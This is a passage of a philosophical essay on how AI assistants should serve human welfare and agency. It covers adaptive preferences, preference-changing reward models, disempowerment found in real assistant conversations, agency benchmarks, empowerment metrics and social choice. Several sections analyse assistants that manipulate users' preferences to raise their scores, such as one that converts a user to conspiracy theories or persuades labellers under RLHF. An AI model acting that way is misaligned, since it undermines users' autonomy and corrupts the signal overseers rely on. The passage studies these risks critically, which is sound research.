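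In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who spent decades carrying bricks at a kiln in Kerala. Men there earned more for lighter work and could move up to better jobs, while women could not. Jayamma did not protest, because she thought this was just how things were. An assistant that treated her acceptance as a preference would see no reason to look for anything better. Conditions at the kiln would fall short of Nussbaum's capability thresholds whether or not Jayamma complained.

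The philosopher H. E. Baber replied in *Adaptive Preference* (2007) that people like Jayamma usually do prefer something better and are merely settling. If Jayamma can choose only between the kiln and no job, taking the kiln job shows that she ranks it above unemployment, but not how she ranks it against the same job at a man's wage. On this view, she is badly off because she isn't getting what she would prefer, so preference satisfaction explains what is wrong with her situation. Baber adds that people who really have acquired a taste for a life that others consider bad are usually better off getting what they now want.

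The survey does not refute Baber, because the widows rated their health, not what they would choose. A widow who called her health good might still have accepted a free visit from a doctor. The figures are better evidence against measuring welfare by how satisfied people say they are. An assistant could test Baber's claim by finding Jayamma a better-paid job and seeing whether she takes it. The adaptive-preference argument is strongest for people who, like the fox, would turn down the better option even when they could have it.

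Serene Khader keeps the concept of adaptive preferences in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) but warns against using it to dismiss the judgement of deprived people. She is concerned with preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, formed in bad conditions and would probably change in better ones. Having such a preference does not mean that someone cannot think for themselves. A woman who eats last and least may value her health but depend on her family's goodwill for a home. If an assistant persuaded her to demand an equal share of the food, she could lose the home and gain nothing. Khader wants development workers to ask people first what they are trying to achieve, then help them change the conditions that force such trade-offs.

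### When the assistant changes the preference

Hardship has usually done its work before an assistant arrives. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study preferences that change while the assistant is acting, partly because of what it does. They add to the usual model a variable θ, which stands for the person's current outlook, including their preferences, beliefs and moods. Each action can now change both the state of the world and the outlook:

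P(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*).

Each outlook has its own reward function, *R*_θ, so two outlooks can rate the same event differently. Designers therefore have to decide whose ratings count. Over *H* steps, they could add up

- *R*_θ₀ at every step, which judges everything by the person's **initial** preferences;
- *R*_θₜ at step *t*, which judges each step by the preferences **current** at the time;
- *R*_θ_H at every step, which judges everything by the **final** preferences.

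One of Carroll and colleagues' examples is Alice, who asks her assistant to keep her on healthy food and to refuse any later requests for junk. Suppose it orders her dinner twice, and that her ratings of the two meals depend on what she last ate. The numbers are illustrative:

| Alice's outlook | Salad | Burger |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, worried about her health | 6 | 2 |
| After a salad, feeling she has earned a treat | 3 | 8 |
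| After a burger, no longer worried | 0 | 10 |

If the assistant orders a salad and then a burger, her current preferences give 6 + 8 = 14. Her final outlook is the one that follows a burger, so her final preferences give 0 + 10 = 10. The totals for all four plans are:

| Plan | Initial | Current | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad, salad | **12** | 9 | 6 |
| Salad, burger | 8 | **14** | 10 |
| Burger, salad | 8 | 2 | 11 |
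| Burger, burger | 4 | 12 | **20** |

Each standard recommends a different plan. Final preferences favour two burgers because the burgers produce an Alice who approves of them.

Carroll and colleagues argue that this choice is already implicit in existing training methods. Training a recommendation system to maximise clicks over time is close to using current preferences, because users click on what they want at that moment. RLHF is closer to using final preferences, because labellers rate a reply after reading it, and a reply that persuades them can score well. Learning someone's reward function once and then optimising it for a long time amounts to using initial preferences. This can lock people into those preferences, as when a therapy chatbot keeps encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that its user endorsed at the start.

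How far ahead the system plans also matters. In another example, Bob rates being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Once he believes the theories, he rates being shown them at 100 and being left alone at −100. If each step is scored by the preferences he holds at that step, showing him the theories for two steps scores −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three steps, the scores are −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and 30, so the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Planning only for the short term is not a general remedy, because clickbait attracts clicks immediately and loses users' trust later.

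Diana's case has the same numbers. She is lying tired on the sofa and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the rewards and how they change can recommend both. Elster's test does not separate the cases either, since both people revert to their earlier outlook as soon as the AI stops. The model leaves out whatever distinguishes them, which might be whether the AI influences the person by deception or whether the person agreed to the influence beforehand.

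Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards, including one that privileges a single "correct" outlook, as idealised preferences do. They found that every standard either rewards influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be practical. Their most careful proposal allows a plan only if, under every outlook the person could reach, it scores at least as well as the AI doing nothing. For both Bob and Diana, the only option it allows is for the AI to do nothing. The analysis assumes that the AI already knows every outlook and how each action changes it, so better goal inference would not solve the problem.

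### Does serving intentions erode control?

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI built to do what people intend will end up changing what they intend, because this is eventually the simplest way to satisfy them. People would lose control of their future while still feeling in control. They think optimisation necessarily leads to this result, and they want designers to make preserving human agency a separate objective, with penalties for any loss of it.

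The argument depends on three premises: that AI can shape people's intentions, that feeling in control does not protect people from this, and that an AI that serves people's intentions gains by changing them.

AI can almost certainly shape people's intentions, since advertising and upbringing already do. In Mitelut and colleagues' simulations, an AI drastically changed people's values even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them.

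Mitelut and colleagues draw on neuroscience to explain the feeling of control. According to one leading theory, the brain predicts the result of an action and compares it with what happens, and a match produces the feeling of having caused it. A match can be misleading, and some experiments suggest that subliminal cues can create a false sense of control. This supports the premise, but these comparisons mostly take about a second, while choosing a career takes much longer. Mitelut and colleagues also suggest that an AI able to predict people's choices with, for example, more than 30% accuracy might pre-empt their agency. For yes-or-no choices, that threshold is below the 50% accuracy expected from tossing a coin. Predicting a choice is also different from controlling it, since a friend can know that you will order coffee without making you order it.

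The premise about optimisation is the weakest. Leaving Bob alone is best however long the system runs if we judge by his initial preferences, and best over two steps if we judge by his current ones. Whether an AI gains by changing someone therefore depends on which preferences count, how far ahead it plans and what it gives up to influence them. This shows a serious risk that an AI will change people's preferences, but not that it must.

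As a remedy, Mitelut and colleagues argue that AI systems, rather than people, must increasingly judge whether an interaction preserves human agency. But an AI making that judgment would be deciding which of a person's future intentions are really the person's own, which is much the same power that they fear.

### Evidence from real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such effects in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the assistant made by the AI company Anthropic. Sharma and McCain worked there at the time. The conversations took place over one week in December 2025. The study counts people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Since transcripts rarely reveal a person's real values, Sharma and colleagues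 mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. Claude Opus 4.5 rated every conversation that passed an initial filter as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic gives the approximate rates in its own summary:

| Potential distortion | A severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the assistant's moral guidance | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
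| Actions | The user hands over decisions across many parts of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software. Some users had the assistant write dozens of messages to a romantic interest, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying.

Signs that a distortion had occurred were rarer. About 1 in 2,100 conversations contained evidence that the user had adopted a false belief, and about 1 in 5,600 contained evidence that the user had acted against their own values. People in the second group often said they regretted sending a message the assistant had drafted, and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

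These people asked the assistant what to do and whether they were in the right, and it told them. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily ceding their judgement, and most were not victims of a plan by the AI. This differs from the process Mitelut and colleagues describe, but a system that learns from users' approval could still learn to encourage people to cede their judgement.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of positive ratings than average, for all three kinds. Ratings were below average where users had apparently acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, but above average where they had adopted false beliefs. Judging by final preferences would therefore catch many of the messages that users regretted but miss the false beliefs.

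Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model trained on preferences favours disempowering replies. For each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such replies, they generated 32 answers and selected the one the model scored highest. The selected answers were about as disempowering as the average answer, so the model's scores did little to encourage or discourage such replies. Choosing among 32 answers is much weaker optimisation than a full training run, so the result does not rule out a larger effect in training.

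In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. The increase also occurred within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot explain all of it. The increase roughly coincided with new Claude models, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different users may have started leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

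The study covers one company's assistant and treats each conversation separately, so it misses anyone who regretted following the advice and never came back to say so. The ratings are also rough. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a rating within that margin could still label a moderate case severe. The figures are more useful for identifying what kinds of problem occur than for estimating how often they do.

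### Testing assistants for support of agency

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested assistants directly. They chose six behaviours that they thought would support a person's ability to shape their own future, and had a language model write 500 user messages for each. Another model graded the replies, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault. The average scores for 25 models were:

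| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Accepts the user's unusual values without steering them towards conventional ones | 42.1% |
| Corrects misinformation in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Leaves important life decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Helps the user learn instead of giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Declines to become a partner or take a professional role | 33.0% |
| Asks for missing information | 24.2% |

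No developer's models scored highest on every measure. Anthropic's models had the highest average for leaving decisions to users, at 59.5%, but the lowest for accepting unusual values, at 25.1%. In the unusual-values tests, a user might care a great deal about palindromes and have to choose between palindromes and money. Newer models were not consistently better. One Claude 3.5 model scored 93.5% for declining relationships with users, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. The newest models in the comparison, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, have since been replaced, so the scores don't describe current assistants.

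It is also debatable whether all six behaviours support agency. In the tests about life decisions, users explicitly ask the assistant to decide for them and give reasons, such as being under stress. Refusing protects their role in the decision but overrides their choice to delegate it. Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as a problem as long as the person's beliefs, values and actions remain their own. When Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to grade a sample of replies, the graders agreed only weakly with each other. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to try to maximise the scores.

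### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is where the company asks the model to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives while caring about their long-term well-being. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to. Claude must not influence people in ways that bypass their reasoning.

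OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec forbids its models from steering users to serve the models' own agenda and from flattering users. If a request seems to conflict with a user's longer-term goals, the model should say so briefly and then respect the user's decision. OpenAI also tells its models not to encourage users to become isolated or emotionally reliant on them.

Both companies start from what users currently want and add some protection for what users would want on reflection. This suits the person who regrets a scripted message, but it is harder to apply to someone with a delusion, who may reflect at length and still endorse the conversation that produced it. The model then has to estimate what the person would endorse if they held true beliefs. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied took place before Anthropic published the constitution, so they don't test whether it works.

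### Raising the score by changing the person

Agency-centred targets do not depend on what people currently want, but several of them have a similar problem because they depend on what people currently do, which an assistant can also change.

Effective empowerment is the clearest case. Someone who always goes through door C, even when B is open too, scores 0 bits. If the assistant convinces them that the rooms are equally good, and they start choosing at random, the score rises to 1 bit, even though they have lost a preference and gained no options. Ordinary empowerment stays at 1 bit throughout, so it does not reward this change.

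Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment power is also harder to raise in this way. It adds up every goal on a fixed list, whether or not the person has it, so persuading someone to swap one goal for another gains nothing. The protection weakens in the compromise version, which weights each goal by its current probability. Suppose the person is equally likely to want B or C, and can get into B half the time and into C every time. With ζ = 2, the sum is

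½ × 0.5² + ½ × 1² = 0.625.

Repairing door B would raise the sum to 1, but talking the person out of wanting B would do the same if the weights change to match their new goal. The assistant would then have no reason to prefer the repair, and would persuade the person instead if that were quicker. Even the original version can reward the assistant for changing what people believe about each other.

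An AI with no incentive to change people may still have no reason to avoid changing them. Someone who lets an assistant script every message to their partner can still write their own. Neither their ordinary empowerment nor their goal-attainment power need fall, and their goal-attainment power might rise if the scripts work. In Sharma and colleagues' terms, though, someone who acts effectively is still not empowered if the values they act on are not their own.

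Capabilities are a better target when hardship has shaped people's preferences. If Jayamma has no real opportunity to earn a man's wage, getting used to that does not give her one. Capabilities offer less protection against an assistant that changes what people value. In London and Heidari's model, an assistant may not take away Ines's taxis while she values both company and learning. If it first convinces her that company doesn't matter, the taxis no longer serve any of her goals, and removing them breaks neither condition for permissibility. London and Heidari could still call the persuasion deception or domination, but that objection would rest on a rule about influence, not on the size of her capability set. Nussbaum's list is less vulnerable to this problem because a capability stays on it whatever Ines thinks. The list also includes being able to plan one's own life, which manipulation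 plausibly damages.

### Limits on influence

A designer could directly restrict the AI's influence on a person's preferences. One of Carroll and colleagues' eight standards does this by requiring those preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the AI. In most of their examples, the only policy this permits is again to do nothing. It would also rule out much of the help a tutor or therapist is meant to give.

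Such a limit also protects preferences shaped by hardship. If Jayamma would have gone on accepting her wage, an assistant barred from changing her preferences could not tell her anything that might make her object. The two objections to preference satisfaction therefore conflict, because worries about adaptive preferences are a reason to change what people want, while worries about manipulation are a reason not to.

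If Baber is right, the conflict is often avoidable. Jayamma already ranks better pay above worse, so the assistant can find her a better job without altering her preferences, and both her earlier and her later self would approve. An assistant that followed Khader would also start by asking what she was trying to achieve. Widening someone's options is safer here than satisfying the preference they express or trying to correct it, because the assistant doesn't have to judge whether the preference is authentic.

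When only persuasion would help, limiting how an assistant influences someone seems more workable than limiting how much. The assistant might say only what it believes to be true, disclose what it is trying to achieve and stop when asked. Under these rules, Diana's trainer could nudge her if she had agreed beforehand, but the system could not feed Bob theories it has no reason to believe. The assistant would still choose which true things to say, though. It could tell Jayamma that the law entitles her to equal pay, or that women who complain tend to lose their jobs. If both are true, her decision may depend on which she hears first.

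## Are more options always better?

Widening Jayamma's options looked safer than accepting her preferences or correcting them. But widening them helps only if extra options leave people at least as well off as before. An assistant that takes this approach also needs a way to tell which of two sets of options is wider.

### Counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, worked out what follows from three modest assumptions about how much freedom a menu offers:

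- **No choice:** all menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
- **Monotonicity:** two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom.

If the ranking is also transitive, counting the options is the only rule that satisfies all three. Suppose the options are ways of getting to work. The train alone and the bus alone offer equal freedom, and adding a bicycle to both keeps them equal, so train and bicycle ranks equal to bus and bicycle. A bicycle alone also ranks equal to a taxi alone, so adding the bus to both makes bus and bicycle equal to bus and taxi. By transitivity, train and bicycle ranks equal to bus and taxi. Swapping one option at a time like this shows that any two menus of the same size are equal. A larger menu always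 ranks higher, because train and bus together rank above the train alone, and adding a bicycle to both gives a menu of three that ranks above a menu of two.

Empowerment produces the same ranking when each action has a certain outcome, because it then equals log₂ *k*, where *k* is the number of outcomes within reach. Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment power also produces this ranking when a person can attain every goal within reach for certain. Anyone who objects to counting options must therefore reject one of the three assumptions, and the objection will apply to these measures too.

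According to *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees 2004), Pattanaik and Xu saw their own result as a kind of impossibility theorem. They thought counting options was so naive that at least one of the assumptions behind the result should be rejected.

### Bad options and near-duplicates

Sen rejected the assumption about single options. Suppose someone wants to walk home, and one rule allows them only to walk while another allows them only to hop on one leg. Neither rule gives them a choice, but Sen thought it absurd to say that both give them the same effective freedom. He objected to monotonicity for a similar reason, because permission to hop gives someone who can already walk nothing worth having.

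The economist James Foster proposed a count that agrees with Sen on both points. It starts from a set of preferences, such as all those a reasonable person might have. A menu "covers" an option if, under every one of these preferences, something on the menu is at least as good as that option. The menu's score is the number of options it covers, including options that are not on it. Suppose everyone reasonable ranks hopping last, but they disagree about walking and cycling:

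| Menu | Options covered | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hop | Hop | 1 |
| Walk | Walk, hop | 2 |
| Walk or hop | Walk, hop | 2 |
| Walk or cycle | Walk, cycle, hop | 3 |

The score ranks every pair of menus, even when neither is better in every respect. But somebody has to decide which preferences are reasonable, and the score still depends on how finely we divide the options. For example, walking gains a point if hopping on the left leg and hopping on the right leg count as separate options.

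Near-duplicate options raise a different problem. The train alone and a blue car alone offer equal freedom by the first assumption. Adding a red car to both keeps them equal by independence, so two cars offer as much freedom as a car and a train. Counting only the options that a reasonable person might choose does not help, because a reasonable person might prefer either colour. Pattanaik and Xu suspected that independence caused the problem, and later proposed sorting similar options into groups and counting the groups. Van Hees objects that this ignores how different the groups are, so that a blue train and a red bus would offer as much choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

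Van Hees tried letting a new option's effect on freedom depend on its distance from the options already on the menu, but this leads to a contradiction. Suppose the options are holidays in Greece of one, two, three or four weeks, and we measure the distance to the nearest option on the menu. One week alone and four weeks alone offer equal freedom. If we add three weeks to both menus, the first offers more freedom, because three is further from one than from four. Two weeks is then equally far from both menus, so adding it keeps the first ahead, and {1, 2, 3} offers more freedom than {2, 3, 4}. But if we add two weeks first and then three, the same reasoning puts {2, 3, 4} ahead. Measuring the distance to the furthest option leads to a similar contradiction. Other theories of diversity avoid these contradictions by starting from different assumptions, so a designer who wants an assistant to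 value variety has to choose among these theories.

Carter (2004) argues that distinguishing freedom from freedom of choice could settle some of these disputes. Someone who is allowed to hop is free to do one more thing, even if that doesn't give them more of a choice worth making. Van Hees likewise thinks preferences affect the value of freedom but not how much of it there is. Both may be right about freedom, but to decide which options to provide, an assistant needs to know how valuable each one is.

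### Flexibility and future tastes

Bad options and near-duplicates cause much less trouble if options matter only as means. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), the economist David Kreps considered someone who picks a menu today and an option from it tomorrow. He assumed that this person never ranks a menu below a smaller one it contains. He also assumed that if adding certain options to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a larger menu that contains it doesn't improve the larger menu either.

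Kreps proved that a ranking meets both conditions exactly when the person chooses as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. Each menu *M* is worth

Σ *p*(*s*) × max over *x* in *M* of *u*(*x*, *s*),

where *s* is a possible taste and *p*(*s*) its probability. This has the same form as the value of an open door as a means. Suppose someone is booking a restaurant and is equally likely to fancy fish or meat when the evening comes:

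| | Fancies fish | Fancies meat |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 10 | 4 |
| Steak | 4 | 10 |
| Pie | 6 | 6 |

Suppose a diner is equally likely to want fish or meat, and values the dish they want at 10 and the other at 4. A restaurant that serves only fish or only steak is then worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7. One that serves both is worth 10, so flexibility adds 3. Adding pie to that menu adds nothing, though it would add 1 to a menu with only fish. Adding a second steak, worth 10.2 when the diner wants meat, would raise the value of the fish and steak menu by only 0.1. The formula therefore gives bad options no weight and near-duplicates very little, without requiring a measure of how similar two dishes are.

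Because the theorem is only an "as if" result, it does not show that people value flexibility only as a means. Someone who is certain to order fish but still wants steak on the menu fits the formula if we credit them with an imaginary taste for steak. Ranking menus by their number of options also fits, if the person has one possible taste for each option, all equally likely, and under each taste that option is worth 1 and every other option is worth 0. So an assistant that maximises noise-free empowerment, like one that adds up attainable goals, ranks menus as if it served somebody equally likely to want any outcome.

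Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that choice has no value except as a means. Suppose it did. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Sensible people disagree about whether to buy insurance. Being able to buy it or go without therefore offers better freedom of choice than having to buy it.
2. Adding free insurance to the menu cannot make that freedom worse.
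3. Every sensible person would take the free insurance, so the other two options add nothing to it. All three together offer no better freedom of choice than free insurance alone.
4. So having to take free insurance offers better freedom of choice than having to buy insurance, although neither offers any choice at all.

Sen could accept this conclusion, since he thought that a person who has to walk is freer than one who has to hop. But then the value of a menu depends partly on how good its best option is, which preference satisfaction already measures. One could instead deny the second step, on the grounds that an obviously best option leaves nothing to decide. An assistant that accepted this would have some reason to withhold the free insurance so that the person still had a decision to make.

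Gustafsson's paradox is a good reason not to treat choice as a separate quantity for an assistant to maximise, but it is a weaker objection to constraints against removing people's options. An assistant that locks a door against someone's will may wrong them even if the options they lose had no value beyond that of the one they would have chosen.

### When fewer options are better

People sometimes want a smaller menu, which Kreps's first condition rules out. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any order to release him. The rope removed options while the song lasted, but it let him hear the song and survive. Empowerment in its basic form doesn't capture this benefit, because it assumes that the agent commits to its actions in advance. Ulysses would therefore count as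 able to listen and sail on without any rope.

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave a formula for such cases in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001):

*U*(*M*) = max [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max *v*(*x*),

with both maximums taken over the menu. Here *u* is how good an option is in the person's own judgement, and *v* is how tempting it is at the time. Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse later requests for junk food, might have *u* = 5 and *v* = 0 for salad, and *u* = 2 and *v* = 2 for a burger. A menu with only salad is worth 5 to her. With both on the menu she still eats the salad, because 5 + 0 is more than 2 + 2, but resisting the burger costs her 2 and the menu is worth only 3. If the burger's temptation rises to 4, she eats it and the menu is worth 2. She has reason to want the burger gone whether or not she would give in.

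Options can also burden people who have no trouble with temptation. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982) that choosing takes time and effort, and that people become responsible for what they could have chosen differently. If prospective parents can test for a disability, for example, others may blame them for declining, which could not have happened before the test existed. Options can also attract threats. A shop may prefer that its cashiers cannot open the safe, because robbers then have less reason to threaten them. Ignoring an unwanted option would not prevent any of these problems, although people usually defend extra options by saying that they can be ignored.

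Having many options may put people off choosing at all. For *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop with either 24 jams or six. The larger display attracted 60% of passing shoppers and the smaller one 40%. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

Later experiments gave mixed results. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants and found an average effect of almost zero, though results varied widely between experiments. *Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed data from about 7,000 participants and found a significant overall effect after allowing for the conditions of each study. Overload was more likely when the options were hard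 to compare, the task was difficult, people were unsure what they liked, or they wanted to choose with little effort.

The two analyses disagree about the average effect, but neither supports a general rule that menus should be short. An assistant can change some of the conditions that cause overload. For example, it could describe six jams and mention that there are 18 others, so that the person has fewer to compare but can still choose any of them. That would not help Alice, who is tempted because she knows she can have the burger.

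### Decisions that close options

People also close options without temptation or confusion, because they want something incompatible with the alternatives. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* identifies this as perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment. A family that has a child has far fewer choices of where to go on holiday. The paper says that assistants should not stand in the way of such families, but nothing in its objective prevents an assistant from doing so.

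Marriage and spending raise the same difficulty. Savings could pay for many things, but spending them on a holiday rules out the others. An assistant that maximised its user's options would recommend spending only when the purchase opened up enough new options, as a training course might. It would preserve the user's ability to have a child, marry or travel, but would have a standing reason to advise against doing any of these.

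An assistant that looks further ahead would change some of this advice, since a couple may be able to do things together that neither could do alone. But it would still support the marriage because of the options it brings, and would oppose it if it reduced options overall. Four repairs are meant to avoid this problem.

**Modelling limited attention.** Heitzig and Potham's measure favours smaller sets of options when people choose unreliably. This addresses overload, but the measure still doesn't account for whether a couple wants a child. Suppose they have 30 options, each satisfying a different goal, and having a child would leave them with 15. If they choose fairly unreliably (βₕ = 3), having a child raises their power slightly, from 2.33 bits to 2.38, and the assistant approves. If they choose more reliably (βₕ = 7), it lowers their power by nearly one bit, and the assistant objects.

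Heitzig and Potham also give a goal its full value of 1 once a person has attained it, so the goal of having a child still counts towards the parents' score after the birth. But a childless couple has already attained the goal of having no child. If having a child has an attainability of 0.9 and ζ = 2, the sum for these two goals is 0.9² + 1² = 1.81 before the birth and 1² + 0² = 1 after it. The couple's power falls from 0.86 bits to 0, even if the child doesn't interfere with anything else they might want to do.

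Weighting each goal by its probability would fix this. If *p* is the probability that the couple wants a child, and they otherwise want to remain childless, the weighted sum is 0.81*p* + (1 − *p*) before the birth and *p* after it. The assistant favours the child once *p* is above about 84%. Counting completed goals therefore helps only if the assistant also estimates what the couple wants, and goal-neutral measures were meant to avoid the need for such estimates.

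Heitzig and Potham's way of adding up people's power creates a further problem. Their model has a fixed population, but suppose a newborn were added. With ξ = 1, two parents with 3 bits each have an aggregate power of 2 bits. Adding a child who also has 3 bits lowers it to 1.42 bits, because each person with limited power adds to the formula's total for disempowerment. The assistant would then have a reason to discourage births even when the parents lost no options. This question of population ethics arises with a family of three, though Heitzig and Potham expect such questions to arise when their measure covers very large settings.

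Heitzig and Potham suggest the constraint that people's combined long-term power must not fall. This would usually let an AI assistant help a couple have a child, because gains in other people's power would offset what the couple lost. But those gains would also let the assistant take options from people without their consent. A separate constraint for each person would prevent that, and would also forbid the assistant from helping the couple.

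**Letting people waive options.** A constraint that protects each person's options works much better if that person can lift it. The assistant may not close someone's options on its own initiative, but it helps them do so when they ask. This rule leads to sensible advice about children, marriage and savings. It also comes close to preference satisfaction, because the person's wishes decide which options stay open. However, the assistant still needs a request and cannot rely on an estimate of what the person wants. Being 84% sure that a couple wants a child, or even 99% sure, would not entitle it to close the alternative for them.

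Waivers are hardest to apply when someone asks for one thing now and the opposite later, as Ulysses did. An assistant that always obeyed the latest request would have untied him, but always obeying the earliest would hold people to decisions they had good reason to change. People sometimes want to limit their own later choices. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin studied a bank in the Philippines that offered customers an account they could not withdraw from until they reached a date or a sum they had chosen. About 28% accepted. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among those offered the account than in a control group. But most customers turned the offer down, so an assistant should not assume that people want their later choices limited.

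A reasonable policy would let people bind themselves after a delay and for a limited time, with more confirmation for steps they could not undo. Alice could have her assistant refuse her burgers until Friday, when she could decide again. A decision to have a child can't be limited in this way, so the assistant would first have to be satisfied that the request was the couple's own and not something it had talked them into.

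## Whose options count when people conflict

A couple can tell an assistant which of their own options to close, but most assistants also affect people who have not asked them for anything. To serve several people, an assistant needs a way to combine their rankings if it aims at preference satisfaction, or a way to weigh one person's options against another's if its target is agency-centred.

### Combining preferences

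Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara share a flat, and an assistant decides whether the living room will have a film, music or quiet this evening. The table gives their utilities, with 1 for each person's best option and 0 for the worst:

| | Film | Music | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cara | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Ana and Cara prefer the film to music, Ana and Ben prefer music to quiet, and Ben and Cara prefer quiet to the film. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever option the assistant picks, two of the three people would prefer another.

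In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, no procedure for ranking three or more options meets all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- It always produces a ranking, never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
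- No single person's preferences always become the group's.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow's procedures use only the order in which people rank things. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so his framework doesn't account for Ana liking music almost as much as the film.

Harsanyi reached a more encouraging result in 1955 by starting from preferences over lotteries. Suppose each person's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, the group's preferences do too, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. Then, apart from a constant, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

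*W* = Σ *wᵢuᵢ*.

With equal weights, music wins with 1.9, ahead of the film with 1.5 and quiet with 1.2. If Cara's weight is doubled, quiet wins with 2.2. The theorem does not determine the right weights, and the axioms provide no way to compare one person's utilities with another's. Harsanyi thought we can make this comparison by imagining ourselves in other people's place. An assistant would need some such comparison to use his formula, and the formula would still give no one extra weight for ending up with little.

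### The liberal paradox

Following a preference that everyone shares might seem safe, since it requires no comparison between people. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that even this can conflict with individual rights. His example concerns one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes, and two possible readers:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
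|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would sooner read the book than expose Lewd to it, and Lewd enjoys the thought of Prude having to read it. Now give each of them a minimal right to decide whether to read the book when the other isn't reading it:

1. Prude decides between reading it and nobody reading it, so nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it.
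2. Lewd decides between reading it and nobody reading it, so Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it.
3. Both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so that is better too.

Sen proved that no procedure that works for all possible preferences can both respect unanimous preferences and let at least two people each decide one personal matter. For some preferences, meeting both requirements would rank every available outcome below another.

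An assistant that follows the unanimous preference would give the book to Prude, who would rather not read it, and keep it from Lewd, who wants to. One that protects their personal choices would let Prude decline and Lewd read, although both like that result less. Designers who protect such choices must therefore accept that sometimes everyone will get an outcome they consider worse.

Ignoring preferences about what other people do could avoid the conflict. But a rule broad enough to discard every preference about other people's lives would also discard the wish to give a kidney to a stranger. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds a similar paradox in the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican idea of freedom, which requires that nobody else has the power to interfere with you at will. It argues that republicans, too, cannot easily avoid the paradox by restricting which preferences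 people may have.

### When one person's power is another's loss

Agency-centred targets don't have to combine people's rankings, but giving one person more power often leaves another with less. Suppose two people must leave the hall through doors B and C, and the room behind each door holds only one person. Whoever goes first can choose either room and has 1 bit of empowerment, while the other must take the remaining room and has 0 bits. If they take turns going first, each averages half a bit. An assistant that always gets its user to the doors first doubles the user's average to 1 bit and reduces the other person's to zero.

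Some kinds of power, such as the ability to read, can be given to one person without taking any from others. But meeting rooms, jobs and political influence are limited, so giving one person more of them can leave less for others.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang and colleagues measure what an assistant takes from a bystander, meaning someone it affects but does not serve. They write *J* for the bystander's effective empowerment with a given assistant. The loss is

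*D* = *J*(reference assistant) − *J*(trained assistant).

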